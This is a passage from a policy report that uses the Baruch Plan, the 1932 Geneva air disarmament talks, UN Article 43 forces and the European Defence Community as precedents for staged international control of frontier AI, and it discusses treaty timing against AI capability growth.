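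This fits Osgood's plan well, but Kennedy's speech was not the only cause. The governments had been negotiating about tests since 1958, and the missile crisis had frightened both of them. Both sides also gave up little, because bombers mattered less now that they had long-range missiles, and testing could continue underground. An earlier informal halt to testing had lasted almost three years when the Soviet Union started again in September 1961, with a large series of tests that it had very likely prepared in advance. The Americans could detect the tests but not the preparations. A country that had paused its AI training could similarly use the pause to prepare for its next large run.

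The exchange of 1991 went much further. On 27 September President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and remove tactical nuclear weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines. He asked the Soviet Union to do the same, and eight days later Mikhail Gorbachev promised similar cuts. Russian President Boris Yeltsin pledged further cuts in January 1992. The pledges covered thousands of warheads, and neither side needed its legislature to ratify them.

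These pledges did not provide for inspections. The Americans could see some weapons leaving ships and bases, but outsiders never confirmed how many warheads Russia destroyed. In the 2000s American officials complained that Russia had not kept all its promises. Russia denied this. Western estimates of how many short-range weapons Russia has left are still very uncertain.

Both leaders had good reasons to make the cuts anyway. A failed coup in Moscow that August had raised fears that some Soviet warheads could fall into the wrong hands, and the Soviet threat to Western Europe had mostly gone. Each side also kept thousands of long-range weapons, so it could survive being cheated on the short-range ones. The 1991 exchange shows that matching steps can be very fast when states can tolerate some cheating. It's much weaker evidence that a state would give up its best AI systems without inspections.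 *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust* (Bidgood and Revill, 2026), written for the UN's disarmament research institute, revisits unilateral initiatives.

### Steps that a state can't take back

A state that has destroyed its weapons or revealed its research secrets can't easily undo the step if its rival cheats. It can only refuse to go further. Lockwood and Thomas (2002), in *Gradualism and Irreversibility*, study two players who can raise their level of cooperation but never lower it, and name disarmament as a possible application. They find that cooperation must be gradual. If both players went straight to full cooperation, neither would have any further cooperation to withhold, so each would have a reason to let the other cooperate alone.

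In one of their examples, a player's payoff is the other's level of cooperation minus half the square of its own. The best joint level is 1. If each player values the next period at 80% of the present one, the best sequence they can sustain starts at 0.4, and each new level is 0.4 plus 0.625 times the square of the last one, which gives 0.50, 0.56, 0.59 and so on. The players pass 0.7 only at the twelfth step, and they approach 0.8 without reaching it. They can't go much further because the gains from extra cooperation shrink as they get close to 1, while the temptation to skip a step does not.

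In this example, players lose little by stopping short of full cooperation. Each gets 0.48 per period at a level of 0.8, compared with 0.50 at full cooperation. But a partial agreement on AI could leave out the most dangerous work, and then the last fifth of cooperation might matter more than all the rest. Lockwood and Thomas also find that, if the gains stay constant up to full cooperation, sufficiently patient players can get as close to it as they like, while less patient players can't cooperate at all.

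Steps that states can reverse don't have this limit, since each state can punish the other by undoing its own steps. Licences and caps on training runs are mostly reversible, while inspections are only partly reversible. This may be a reason to rely on caps before asking anyone to share secrets or destroy chips. But some steps may give states less reason to reverse them. Lockwood and Thomas describe theories in which early tariff cuts move workers out of protected industries, so governments gain less from raising tariffs again. AI companies that had rebuilt their data centres for inspection might similarly have less reason to oppose the next step.

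### AI may outrun the timetable

The main objection to staged transfer for AI is that it's too slow. One common measure of AI progress is the length of the tasks that the best systems can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Anthropic put the doubling time of this measure at roughly four months in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026). The UK AI Security Institute found 4.2 months in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026). At four months per doubling, a five-year plan spans 15 doublings. If AI could do one-hour tasks when the states signed, by the end it would be doing tasks of about 33,000 hours, or some 16 years of full-time work.

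Nobody should take that figure literally. METR, the research group that developed the measure, says in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that its current tests are unreliable above 16 hours. The trend could also slow. But even if the doubling time returned to its earlier average of about seven months, the time horizon would double more than eight times in five years, a nearly 400-fold increase.

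Treaties rarely move this fast. The Montreal Protocol took effect about 15 months after governments adopted it, long enough for nearly four doublings. The Kyoto Protocol took more than seven years, long enough for over 20 doublings. If a treaty on AI had one step a year, the systems it covered would be about eight times as capable by this measure at each step as at the step before. States could spend two years learning to inspect a kind of data centre that no longer matters by the time they are ready.

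Rapid progress also makes later steps riskier than earlier ones. Suppose the stakes double with each of the ten steps, while their total stays the same. The tenth step then accounts for just over half of the total, so a state whose rival cheats at that point loses about 1 instead of 0.2. The rival may also care less about future steps if it thinks one more year of AI progress will put it beyond punishment.

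Supporters of staged transfer could reply that states can tie each step to an agreed level of AI capability instead of a fixed date. For example, members might have to open their largest data centres within 30 days after any member's system completes a set of month-long tasks. The steps would then come sooner if AI advanced faster. But the tests would have to keep working as systems improved, and METR's difficulties suggest that this would be hard. A government could also delay a step by keeping its best system away from the testers. And several steps could fall due within a few months, before anyone had checked the first.

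Another option is to make AI development wait for verification. No member could start a training run above the next size limit until inspectors had confirmed that every member had completed the last step. This would keep the technology from advancing faster than the treaty, but states would have to accept a binding cap at the start, which is one of the hardest things to ask of the leader. A state that was behind would also have a reason to obstruct the inspectors, because the delay would hold the leader back. It could help to set a deadline after which the other members could resume development if one state was still obstructing, though the race might then start again.

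The best design probably uses both conditions. A rise in capability would make the next step due, but members would keep to the existing cap until inspectors had confirmed that the previous step was complete. Legislatures could approve the whole sequence at the start to avoid a new vote at every step, but they would be agreeing to hand over control of systems that nobody had yet seen. The states would also have to decide who could certify that a step was complete and which powers to hand over first. In 1946 the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on whether controls on atomic energy should come before or after the destruction of American bombs.

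## Why did the plan to hand over atomic energy in stages fail in 1946?

In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it offered to give them up, in stages, once an international authority controlled atomic energy everywhere. This is the closest precedent for a state that leads in AI offering to share control. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. The two governments argued about the order for three years without carrying out any part of the plan, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

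The United States and the Soviet Union had both accepted the idea of stages months before the UN talks began. In November 1945 the United States, Britain and Canada declared that a United Nations commission should work "by separate stages", each of which would build the confidence needed for the next. The Soviet Union agreed to the same words in Moscow that December. According to *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for the US Congress, the Soviets agreed mainly in return for close ties between the new UN Atomic Energy Commission and the Security Council, where they had a veto.

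### An authority that would own the dangerous work

In January 1946 the US Secretary of State, James Byrnes, asked a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to work out an American policy. Five consultants did most of the work. Their chairman was David Lilienthal, who ran a public power company, and their best-known member was J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had led the laboratory that designed the bomb. Their *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) became known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

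The consultants thought inspectors could not reliably enforce a ban on bombs if every country was allowed to develop atomic energy, because the same mines, plants and reactors could serve both peaceful and military purposes. An inspector who found a reactor making plutonium would have to work out what its owner meant to do with the plutonium. It would take a great many inspectors to follow the material from the mine to the finished product in every country. They would need to be experts in a fast-changing science, and the consultants doubted that good scientists would want to work as police. The consultants also expected Americans to find crowds of foreign inspectors as obnoxious as anyone else would. As long as countries ran dangerous plants of their own, each would suspect the others and be tempted to start a secret bomb project.

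The consultants therefore proposed that an Atomic Development Authority should own and run everything dangerous, including the world's uranium mines and the reactors that made plutonium. Any country running such a reactor would then be breaking the rules, whatever the reactor's purpose, so inspectors would not have to guess the country's intentions. The Authority would also do research, partly to attract able staff and partly so that no country could discover a new route to the bomb before the Authority's inspectors knew what to look for.

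Countries could keep safer work, such as small research reactors, under licence. They could also run power stations on "denatured" fuel, which the consultants wrongly believed could be contaminated to make it hard to use in a bomb. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) says that this kind of denaturing isn't technically possible. The plan also relied on uranium being rare enough to control at the mine, but geologists had found much more of it by the 1950s, as *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026) points out.

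The consultants sensibly proposed that the Authority spread its plants across several countries, so that no country would be left with all of them if the scheme collapsed. They estimated that a country that seized the plants on its soil would need about a year to make enough bombs to be a serious threat. Other countries could use that year, the breakout time, to respond, if necessary by going to war with conventional weapons. Acheson described the plan mainly as a warning device.

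At first the consultants wrote no timetable, because they thought it bad tactics to build distrust of other countries into the plan. Acheson's committee insisted on one. Vannevar Bush, who had directed American wartime science, pointed out that the United States had sent most of its soldiers home while the Soviet Union had kept its large armies. If America gave up the bomb in one step, he argued, the Soviet Union would be the stronger power. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, wanted the stages spelled out so that Americans could see what position they would be in if another country cheated. The consultants reluctantly added a section on stages, but it fixed only the first, a survey of raw materials, and left most of the others to negotiation.

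### Baruch's punishments

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom the Senate trusted, to present the American plan. Baruch presented it at the UN Atomic Energy Commission's first meeting on 14 June 1946. He kept the Authority but weakened its control over mining, partly because mining companies had lobbied him. The Authority would control mined uranium, but companies and governments could keep running the mines.

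Baruch's main change was to add punishment. According to OSTI's *international control*, the consultants had deliberately said nothing about enforcement because they did not want to suggest that they mistrusted the Soviet Union. Baruch thought a warning was worth little without a penalty, especially as he estimated the warning time at three months to a year. He proposed immediate punishment for any country that made a bomb, seized one of the Authority's plants or seriously obstructed its work. No permanent member of the Security Council could veto the punishment.

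Because the ultimate punishment was war, Baruch was in effect asking the Soviet Union to let other countries vote for a war against it. Wu reports that Acheson's and Lilienthal's groups unanimously opposed the idea as unworkable. The idea also reversed American policy. When governments drafted the UN Charter in 1945, the United States insisted on a veto so that others could not send American forces into battle without its consent.

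### Who would give up what, and when

The Americans never published a full timetable. The table below combines what the Acheson-Lilienthal report and Baruch's proposals said about it, in roughly the order they implied.

| Step | What the Soviet Union would open or give up | What the United States would open or give up |
|---|---|---|
| Survey of raw materials (first) | The location and size of its uranium and thorium deposits | The same for its own deposits, but nothing about its bombs |
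| Transfer of mines and plants (dates to be negotiated) | Control of its uranium and thorium, and the right to build its own plants for bomb material | Control of its uranium and thorium, and later its large working plants |
| Release of information (as the Authority took over each activity) | Whatever it knew about that activity | Basic theory during the talks, then practical know-how, with weapon designs near the end |
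| End of bomb production (once controls were working) | Its secret bomb project | Its production of new bombs |
| Disposal of bombs (once safeguards protected everyone) | Nothing, as it had none | Its whole stockpile, with the nuclear fuel going to peaceful uses |

The first step would have required the Soviet Union to give up much more than the United States. Henry Wallace, the US Secretary of Commerce, told Truman in July 1946 that the Soviet Union's only two bargaining chips were American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium. The plan asked it to give up both at once, after which the United States would decide whether to continue. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, because the United States could have stopped after the survey having given up very little.

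The Soviet newspaper *Pravda* objected that the United States would be free to go on making bombs through most of the staged handover. The Acheson-Lilienthal report had deliberately left open when production would stop, and Acheson wrote in his covering letter that the US government would decide this in light of American security. Baruch said only that production would end once control was working.

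Someone also had to decide when each stage was complete. In its first report, the UN Atomic Energy Commission proposed to do this itself. It had 12 members and decided by majority vote, and only Poland regularly sided with the Soviet Union. The Americans and their friends could therefore have declared that a Soviet step was incomplete, or that an American one was not yet due. D. V. Skobeltsyn, a physicist who advised the Soviet delegation, expected any controlling body to be American in practice.

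### Gromyko's reverse order

On 19 June, five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed the opposite sequence. Countries would first sign a convention banning the production and use of atomic weapons, and destroy all existing bombs within three months. Each government would punish violators under its own laws, and the veto would stay. Meanwhile, one committee would study the exchange of scientific information and another would look for ways to make sure countries kept the ban.

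Under this plan, the United States would have given up its bombs before anyone had agreed on how to check the Soviet Union. Wu notes that the Soviet side accepted that the first agreement did not guarantee a second. Truman told Baruch that America should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure that nobody else could arm. Each government had good reason to refuse the other's demand that it go first.

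In July Gromyko rejected the American plan, as a whole and in its separate parts. The Commission turned to a committee of scientists, who reported in October that they saw no technical reason why effective control would be impossible. At the end of December the Commission voted ten to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, to approve a report based largely on the American proposals. The vote had little practical value because the plan could not work without the Soviet Union.

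### Why "at the same time" failed as well

The Soviet position moved a little in 1947, when the Soviet Union proposed 12 amendments to the Commission's report and accepted periodic inspections of the plants that countries declared. But countries would still own those plants, and no inspectors could be stationed permanently on their soil. The majority replied that these proposals "virtually ignored" secret plants, which were the main danger.

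Even the word "destruction" was disputed. The Soviet Union wanted a clear promise to destroy the bombs, while the Americans pointed out that breaking up a bomb leaves its nuclear fuel intact, so whoever kept the fuel could build another. The Americans wanted to settle who would control the fuel, but the Soviet delegate refused to discuss control separately from destruction.

In the autumn of 1948 the Soviet Union offered what looked like a compromise. Countries would sign two conventions, one to ban atomic weapons and one to set up international control, and bring both into force on the same day, so neither side would formally have to go first. The UN General Assembly rejected the offer and endorsed the majority plan by 40 votes to 6, with 4 abstentions.

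The Soviet offer was hard to accept because destroying the bombs would take much less time than inspecting for new ones. Suppose both conventions had taken effect on 1 January 1949, with the three-month deadline for destroying bombs that Gromyko had proposed in 1946. The United States would have had no bombs by April, while the control body would still have been hiring inspectors, who then had to search a country of 22 million square kilometres. If that took three years, the United States would have spent 33 months without bombs and without knowing whether the Soviet Union was building any. If the United States had instead kept its bombs until the inspectors finished, the two sides would have been following the order in the American plan.

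In principle, the two sides could have traded smaller steps, with the United States dismantling a fifth of its bombs each time the inspectors finished a fifth of their work. But the United States closely guarded the size of its stockpile, partly because it was so small. Zaidi and Dafoe put it at 13 bombs at the end of 1947 and 50 in 1948. Anyone who watched the United States destroy a fifth of its bombs could have worked out the total.

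The 1948 offer also did not resolve the older disagreement about control. The Soviet Union still took control to mean periodic visits to plants that countries owned, while the majority still took it to mean an Authority that owned the plants. The offer came at a terrible time, when Soviet forces were blockading West Berlin and the Soviet Union was less than a year from its first atomic bomb test.

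### Which explanation is the most convincing?

Stalin's bomb project was probably the most important reason the plan failed. Historians generally believe he was fully committed to it after August 1945, and the first Soviet experimental reactor started up on 25 December 1946, a few days before the Commission voted. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain Stalin would not have given up the bomb. If he was right, no order of steps would have produced an agreement. But evidence from the Soviet side is still thin. The documents in Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the talks carefully without necessarily believing an agreement was possible or even desirable.

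American behaviour may also have strengthened Stalin's resolve. Henry Stimson, the US Secretary of War until September 1945, wanted to bring the Soviet Union into atomic development early to avoid an arms race. But Truman's government consulted Britain and Canada first, which Soviet leaders may have seen as a conspiracy. Nobody can know whether Stimson's approach would have worked.

The Soviet Union refused inspection partly because secrecy hid how badly the war had weakened the country. Inspectors with free access would also have found the sites that an enemy would want to bomb, and several senior American generals favoured attacking the Soviet Union before it had atomic weapons. The consultants had hoped that international ownership would reduce the need for inspectors, but foreigners running mines and reactors on Soviet soil seemed even worse to Soviet officials. Zaidi and Dafoe find it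 hard to imagine any system that would have given the United States enough information without looking like a mortal threat to the Soviet Union.

Some Americans were more sincere about the plan than others. The consultants seem to have believed in it. Baruch was more interested in winning, according to Williams (2005) in *The Quick and the Dead*, and thought America could get what it wanted because "we've got it and they haven't". The United States tested two bombs at Bikini Atoll in July 1946, within weeks of Baruch's speech. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that by mid-1946 the American government was negotiating only for propaganda, and they say much the same of the Soviet side. Even a sincere president would have had trouble carrying out the plan, because the bomb made up for the shortage of American troops. Wu quotes the historian Bernhard Bechhoefer, who thought that by January 1947 Soviet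 acceptance "would leave the United States naked".

American officials were also too confident about their lead. Bush and the chemist James Conant correctly estimated in 1945 that the Soviet Union could build a bomb in three to four years, but Groves thought 20 years more likely. A government has little reason to trade away a monopoly it expects to keep for 20 years, but should want a deal quickly if it expects to lose that monopoly in four.

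Negotiators argued at length about the veto, but it probably mattered least. If a great power broke the agreement, the others could punish it only by threatening war, which they could do regardless of the Security Council's rules. Bechhoefer thought Baruch's demand on the veto gave the Soviet Union an easy reason to reject the plan without discussing control itself. In 1947 the Soviet Union suggested that the control body might take some decisions by majority vote "in appropriate cases". Wu thinks the United States could have tested what that meant by being more flexible.

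The order of the steps mattered more than the veto, but it also resulted from the other problems. Both governments expected to be cheated, so each wanted to give up its most valuable asset last. The Americans could at least have said exactly which event would make them stop producing bombs. Bush had wanted the stages defined clearly enough to reassure other countries, and the plan's vagueness gave the Soviet Union a fair objection. Naming the event would probably not have persuaded Stalin, but his answer would have been more revealing.

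Zaidi and Dafoe judge that the plan's failure was "overdetermined", meaning it had more than enough causes. They doubt that better policymaking would have saved the plan. Success would have needed something much more drastic, such as Stalin's death in 1945, equal military strength on both sides, or leaders who were far more worried about an arms race. The 1946 failure is therefore weak evidence about whether a staged transfer can work once it has begun, but better evidence that stages alone can't solve the commitment problem between two governments that each expect the other to cheat.

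### How AI differs

Zaidi and Dafoe list seven differences between AI and early nuclear technology.

| | Nuclear technology in the 1940s | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who develops it | Governments | Mostly private companies |
| Secrecy | Closely guarded, apart from the basic science | More public and international |
| Economic use | Unclear, and in only a few places | Already large and worldwide |
| Danger | Easy to understand | Subtler, and more dependent on theory |
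| Preventing accidents | Probably easier | Probably harder, because the systems adapt |
| Checking from outside | Tests and supplies of material fairly easy to monitor | Harder, with more disruption to industry |
| Military value of having more | Levels off once a country can always retaliate | No obvious limit |

All seven would tend to make AI harder to control. But the nuclear comparison fits frontier AI better than AI in general, because frontier AI depends on large data centres and a few chip suppliers. Private ownership matters a great deal for staged transfer, since Truman could offer to hand over plants that his government owned, while a president today would be offering facilities that are privately owned.

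Zaidi and Dafoe also point to differences between 1946 and today. In 1946 the world had just been through a catastrophic war and had seen what the bomb did to two cities, which made radical proposals easier to take seriously. AI may not cause such visible harm before governments try to control it. On the other hand, today's great powers know more about each other, and Zaidi and Dafoe thought in 2021 that relations between them were much less zero-sum, though the fight over chips has made that view look optimistic.

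Staged commitments could also be easier for AI because both countries have something to give up. The United States has most of the world's compute, but China also has advanced AI systems. The two could take steps of the same kind, such as opening up their data centres, which was impossible in 1946, when only the United States had bombs.

### The agency that states accepted in 1957

Governments eventually settled for much less. In his "Atoms for Peace" speech in December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed an international agency to supply nuclear material for peaceful purposes. The International Atomic Energy Agency began work in 1957. Its founding treaty needed ratification by 18 states, including at least three of Canada, France, the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States, so no two of those five could have blocked it. The Soviet Union joined at the start.

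The agency could hold and distribute nuclear material, help countries with peaceful projects, and set rules to keep those projects from being used for military purposes. It could inspect projects that it supported, or others if the states concerned asked. States kept their mines, reactors and fuel plants, and the nuclear powers kept their bombs. A country could join without opening its own nuclear programme to inspection. In this report's terms, the agency had oversight of limited areas, whereas the Atomic Development Authority would have had executive control.

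This arrangement was easier to accept because members gained technical help and gave up little, but it was also a weaker barrier to the bomb. Summerscales names India among the countries that received peaceful nuclear help and later built weapons. The agency's inspectors gained a much wider role after the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which required members without nuclear weapons to accept checks on all their nuclear material. The agency reports breaches of safeguards agreements to the Security Council, where the five permanent members still have the veto that Baruch wanted to remove.

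## Why did plans for joint air forces and joint armies fail?

Between 1932 and 1954, governments negotiated three plans to pool the forces they relied on for defence: bombers at Geneva, troops for the United Nations, and whole armies in Western Europe. All three plans failed before any state had handed over a unit. However, members of NATO, the Western military alliance, have put forces under a common command since 1951. They may have been willing to do so because they can take those forces back.

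### Bombers and airliners at Geneva

After the First World War, many people in Britain expected the next war to begin with a "knock-out blow", in which hundreds or thousands of bombers would attack cities without warning and force a surrender within weeks. Stanley Baldwin, a former prime minister, told Parliament in November 1932 that "the bomber will always get through". Holman (2010), in *World police for world peace*, notes that in the same speech Baldwin spoke favourably, though not very hopefully, of abolishing all air forces and putting civil aviation under international control. Like some writers on superintelligence today, he thought there was no good defence against the new technology.

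In February 1932, about 60 governments began meeting in Geneva for a disarmament conference under the League of Nations, the forerunner of the UN. In the first week, André Tardieu, the head of the French delegation, proposed that states put their heaviest bombers at the League's disposal and let an international body run civil aviation. A second French plan, in November, added a standing League air force.

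The French plan included airlines because an airliner could carry the same weight in bombs as in passengers. If governments scrapped their air forces but kept their airlines, the country with the most airliners would have the strongest improvised air force. P. R. C. Groves, a former British air representative at the League, had warned of this in 1922, when British airlines were few and weak compared with those on the Continent. Supporters of the French plan doubted that inspections could remove the danger, since even an airliner that broke no rules could drop bombs. They wanted common ownership instead, much as the American consultants did for atomic energy in 1946.

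The British government preferred supervision of civil aviation. Its draft treaty of 16 March 1933 (League of Nations, *Draft Convention*, 1933) would have banned bombing from the air immediately, "except for police purposes in certain outlying regions". Britain was using aircraft to control parts of Iraq and the Indian frontier, and planes kept for that purpose could also have bombed a European city. A permanent commission would then have worked out how to abolish military aircraft, but the treaty made abolition depend on "effective supervision" of civil aviation.

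In the meantime, League inspectors could have examined any civil aircraft at reasonable times. If they found one designed for war, its government would have had to suspend or cancel the aircraft's licence. States would also have had to get rid of half their surplus military planes by June 1936 and the rest by the end of the five-year treaty.

### How the conditions formed a circle

Each of the main governments could say it was willing to disarm in the air, or at least to discuss doing so, but their conditions were incompatible.

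| Government | What it might accept | Its condition |
|---|---|---|
| France | Giving up its national bombers | International control of civil aviation, and protection from the League |
| Britain | Abolishing all military aircraft | Effective supervision of civil aviation |
| United States, Canada, Japan and Argentina | International control of airlines in Europe | No such control in other regions |
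| Germany | Staying without an air force | Other countries disarming too |

Britain would not abolish its air force until supervision of civil aviation worked. France did not think supervision could work unless an international body ran the airlines, and four governments outside Europe refused to let such a body run theirs. Without a solution for civil aviation, countries would keep their air forces, which gave Germany a reason to demand an air force too. The prospect of a German air force then gave France a reason to keep its own.

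British ministers may have overstated one part of this circle, the opposition of other governments. When Sir John Simon, the Foreign Secretary, had to tell Parliament which governments had opposed international control, he named only the four, whose declaration of April 1933 concerned "non-European regions" (Hansard, *HC Deb 30 July 1934 vol 292 cc2314-5W*, 1934). A scheme limited to Europe was therefore still open. Jonathan Griffin, who campaigned for one, accused the British government of refusing to commit itself while falsely claiming that other countries would not accept the idea. But a European scheme would have left the Americans and Japanese with their air forces, and it is not clear that Britain, with an empire in Asia, would have given up its own on those terms.

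### What Germany's departure did

The Treaty of Versailles had forbidden Germany to have an air force after the First World War. The British draft offered Germany an army as large as the French army at home, with 200,000 men each, but no military aeroplanes. Britain, France, Italy, Japan, the Soviet Union and the United States could each have kept 500, and Poland 200. States that had none in January 1933, including Germany, could not have acquired any for the life of the new treaty.

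In October 1933 Simon presented a revised plan with two stages of about four years each. Inspections would begin in the first stage, but the heavily armed countries would not make their main cuts until the second. Germany left the conference the same day and announced that it would also leave the League. Hitler had been in power since January and was already preparing to build an air force in secret, so he would probably have rejected any plan that prevented this. But a timetable that made Germany go through a trial period first gave him a good excuse to leave, much as the vague American timetable later gave the Soviet Union a fair objection.

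After Germany left the conference, an agreement among the remaining states would have disarmed France and Britain while leaving the country they feared most free to rearm. In April 1934 the French government refused to negotiate further on terms that accepted German rearmament. The conference's main commission last met that June, and Germany publicly announced its air force in March 1935.

No joint force replaced the bombers. Britain began expanding its own air force in 1934, and a proposal for Western European countries to promise each other air support also failed. When a member of Parliament asked in June 1935 about restarting the talks on aviation, the minister Anthony Eden saw no use in it "until an understanding is reached", according to Hansard's *HC Deb 05 June 1935 vol 302 cc1842-3* (1935).

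### The air police that campaigners wanted

Campaigners in Britain had meanwhile worked out how an international air force might operate. Philip Noel Baker, a scholar of international relations, published one of the best-known plans in 1934. Once states had disbanded their own air forces, the League would keep about 1,000 aircraft in Europe at a cost of up to £20 million a year, a fifth of what Europe was spending on air forces. All would be fighters, because the only aircraft left to fight would be converted airliners. The commander would come from a small country such as Sweden or the Netherlands, because the great powers would not trust a rival's officer. The bases would be in small countries too, so that no powerful government could seize the aircraft and use them against a weaker neighbour.

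This deals sensibly with the problem of the host, which a jointly owned data centre would also face. But the plan depended on nearly every state joining. By 1937, when it was clear that Germany and Italy would stay out, the former air force officer L. E. O. Charlton thought the League would need about 3,000 aircraft, a third more than the largest national air force. A joint force costs its members much more if strong states stay out.

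The planners also disagreed about who should serve in the force. Some wanted national contingents, because governments would find them easier to accept. Most, including Charlton, wanted mixed units that would be loyal to the League. Sceptics such as J. M. Spaight, a lawyer at the British Air Ministry, thought no nation would let the League decide on war and peace. Spaight argued that Europe would have to become a federation before it could have a common air force. The same choice between national contingents and a fused army came up again in the 1950s.

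### Troops for the United Nations

The founders of the UN chose national contingents. Article 43 of the UN Charter requires all members to make armed forces available to the Security Council when it calls for them, but only under special agreements that each state negotiates and ratifies. The Charter therefore leaves the details that make this general promise binding to later negotiation.

The Council gave the first stage of that work to the Military Staff Committee, which consists of the chiefs of staff of the five permanent members or their representatives. The committee reported on 30 April 1947. The United Nations' *Article 43* reprints the report's 41 articles with each country's position. The five powers had agreed on 25 of them without conditions. Forces would remain under national command until the Council called on them. Even then, each contingent would keep its own commander, who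 could talk directly to his government. Any permanent member could veto a Council decision to use the forces.

They disagreed mainly about how much each of the five should contribute and where the forces should be.

| Issue | Soviet Union | United States, Britain and China |
|---|---|---|
| Contributions of the five powers | Equal in size and in their mix of land, sea and air forces | "Comparable" overall, with very different mixes allowed |
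| Location before a call | Inside each state's own borders, with an exception for former enemy countries | Anywhere the state had a legal right to keep them |
| Return after an operation | Home within 30 to 90 days, unless the Council decided otherwise | Back to agreed locations as soon as possible, on dates set by the Council |
| Bases | Help and rights of passage by specific agreement | A general guarantee of passage and use of available bases |

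France supported the "comparable" rule but wanted the agreements to name the bases. The United States had forces and bases in many parts of the world, while the Soviet Union had few outside Europe and its borderlands. The American position would have let forces already abroad stay there under a UN label, and the Soviet position would have brought them home.

Strict equality would also have made the force very small. If China, which was fighting a civil war, could spare only ten bombers, each of the other four powers would also have provided ten, making 50 in all, however many the United States had. A power could have asked for an exception, but the Security Council would have had to grant it, and the Soviet Union could have vetoed that. Strict equality resembles the rule in which everyone matches the lowest pledge. That rule works well when members have similar resources, but otherwise the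 weakest member can hold down the total.

Under the "comparable" rule, two countries could have made contributions that were equal on paper without having the same influence over an operation. If the Americans supplied most of the aircraft and ships while the Soviet Union supplied mainly infantry, the Americans would control the forces that could strike quickly and far away.

The Soviet Union would accept two other articles, on the total size of the force, only if it got equal contributions. The Security Council tried to settle the contributions first, failed, and never discussed the other disputed articles. It last debated the report on 15 July 1947. No state has ever signed an Article 43 agreement.

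These disputes were real, but the plan probably failed for a simpler reason. The five powers had little to gain or fear from it, so none had a strong reason to compromise. The Cold War was beginning, and the veto meant that the force could never act against any of them or against a state that one of them chose to protect. It could only police the rest of the world, which was useful but not essential to them.

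UN peacekeeping took the force's place. States lend troops for each mission and can bring them home, which makes lending easier but makes the missions fragile. Ten Belgian peacekeepers were murdered in Rwanda in April 1994, at the start of the genocide. Belgium then withdrew its contingent, the best equipped in the mission, and the Security Council cut the rest of the mission to 270 people.

### A European army

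The European Defence Community (EDC) would have pooled far more power than either of the earlier plans. After the Korean War began in 1950, the United States wanted West German soldiers to help defend Europe against the Soviet Union. France, which Germany had occupied six years earlier, did not want a German army. Its prime minister, René Pleven, proposed putting German soldiers into a European army instead. On 27 May 1952, France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg signed a treaty to create one.

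The six countries would have had one army, with a common budget and arms purchases, under an executive called the Commissariat. Member states could have kept national forces for overseas territories and a few other purposes, but their main forces in Europe would have merged. NATO's supreme commander, an American, would have commanded the European army in wartime. The treaty was to last 50 years. States have rarely accepted executive control on this scale.

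Some countries would have had to give up much more than others. West Germany had no army to lose, and a linked treaty made the end of the Allied occupation depend on the EDC. France had an army, a war in Indochina and an empire. Under the EDC treaty, it could have withdrawn troops from the joint army for a serious overseas crisis, but only with the NATO commander's agreement.

All six countries had to ratify the treaty before it could take effect. West Germany, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg did so. In Italy, parliamentary committees approved the treaty, but the full chamber never voted because France had already failed to ratify it, according to Il Foglio's *Una proposta creativa per la difesa comune europea* (2026). Some Italian leaders also hoped to trade ratification for Western support in a border dispute with Yugoslavia over Trieste. Italy lost very little by waiting, since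 its ratification would have had no effect without France's.

French governments were waiting for a promise that British and American troops would stay on the Continent. Finabel (2026), a European centre for cooperation between armies, reports that Britain's lack of interest increased French fears of being stuck in an organisation that Germany would dominate. In April 1954 Britain agreed to place a division alongside the European forces and to consult the six prospective members about its troops, and President Eisenhower promised that the United States would keep a fair share of the forces needed in Europe. But neither government promised a fixed number of soldiers for a fixed period.

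The French prime minister, Pierre Mendès France, made a last attempt to change the terms that August, asking for an eight-year veto over important decisions and a right to leave if British and American troops left the Continent. The four countries that had ratified the treaty rejected his terms and made a counterproposal, according to Verfassungsblog's *On Reviving the 1952 European Defence Community* (2026). On 30 August the French National Assembly used a procedural motion to drop the treaty without debating its merits. The motion passed by 319 votes to 264, with Gaullists and Communists voting together, according to Gli Stati Generali's *Ottocento miliardi per non difendersi*. It would have failed if 28 of its supporters had voted against it.

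The fear of a Soviet invasion, which had led to the plan, had also faded by then. Stalin had died in March 1953, and the fighting in Korea had stopped that July. When ratification takes two years, a state's original reasons for signing a treaty may no longer apply.

### What replaced the European army

The governments found a substitute within weeks. At a conference in London in September 1954, Eden, now Foreign Secretary, promised to keep four divisions and a tactical air force on the Continent, and not to withdraw them against the wishes of most of Britain's partners. An "acute overseas emergency" would release Britain from the promise. France had wanted such a commitment for years but got it only after its parliament had rejected the treaty.

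In October the governments signed agreements in Paris that admitted West Germany to NATO and created the Western European Union, a looser defence organisation that included Britain. One of the documents in *The Organisation of Collective Self-Defence* set up an agency to control members' armaments. West Germany would have its own army, but it promised not to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons on its soil. All the parties had ratified the agreements by 5 May 1955, little more than six months after signing.

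France therefore failed to prevent a German army, although NATO command, arms limits and British troops would restrain it. Each of these restraints left national governments with more power than the EDC would have. The speed of the new agreement suggests that France could accept a rearmed Germany if Britain shared the risk. It is weaker evidence about whether France objected to losing its own army, because the new agreement also removed that problem.

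Some Europeans now want to revive the EDC. In *European Defense Integration after Trump's Re-Election* (2024), the law professor Federico Fabbrini argues that the treaty could still take effect if France and Italy ratified it. The Italian deputy Mauro Del Barba introduced a ratification bill in April 2025, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *That boost needed by the European Defence Community*. By June 2026, there were bills in both houses of the Italian parliament.

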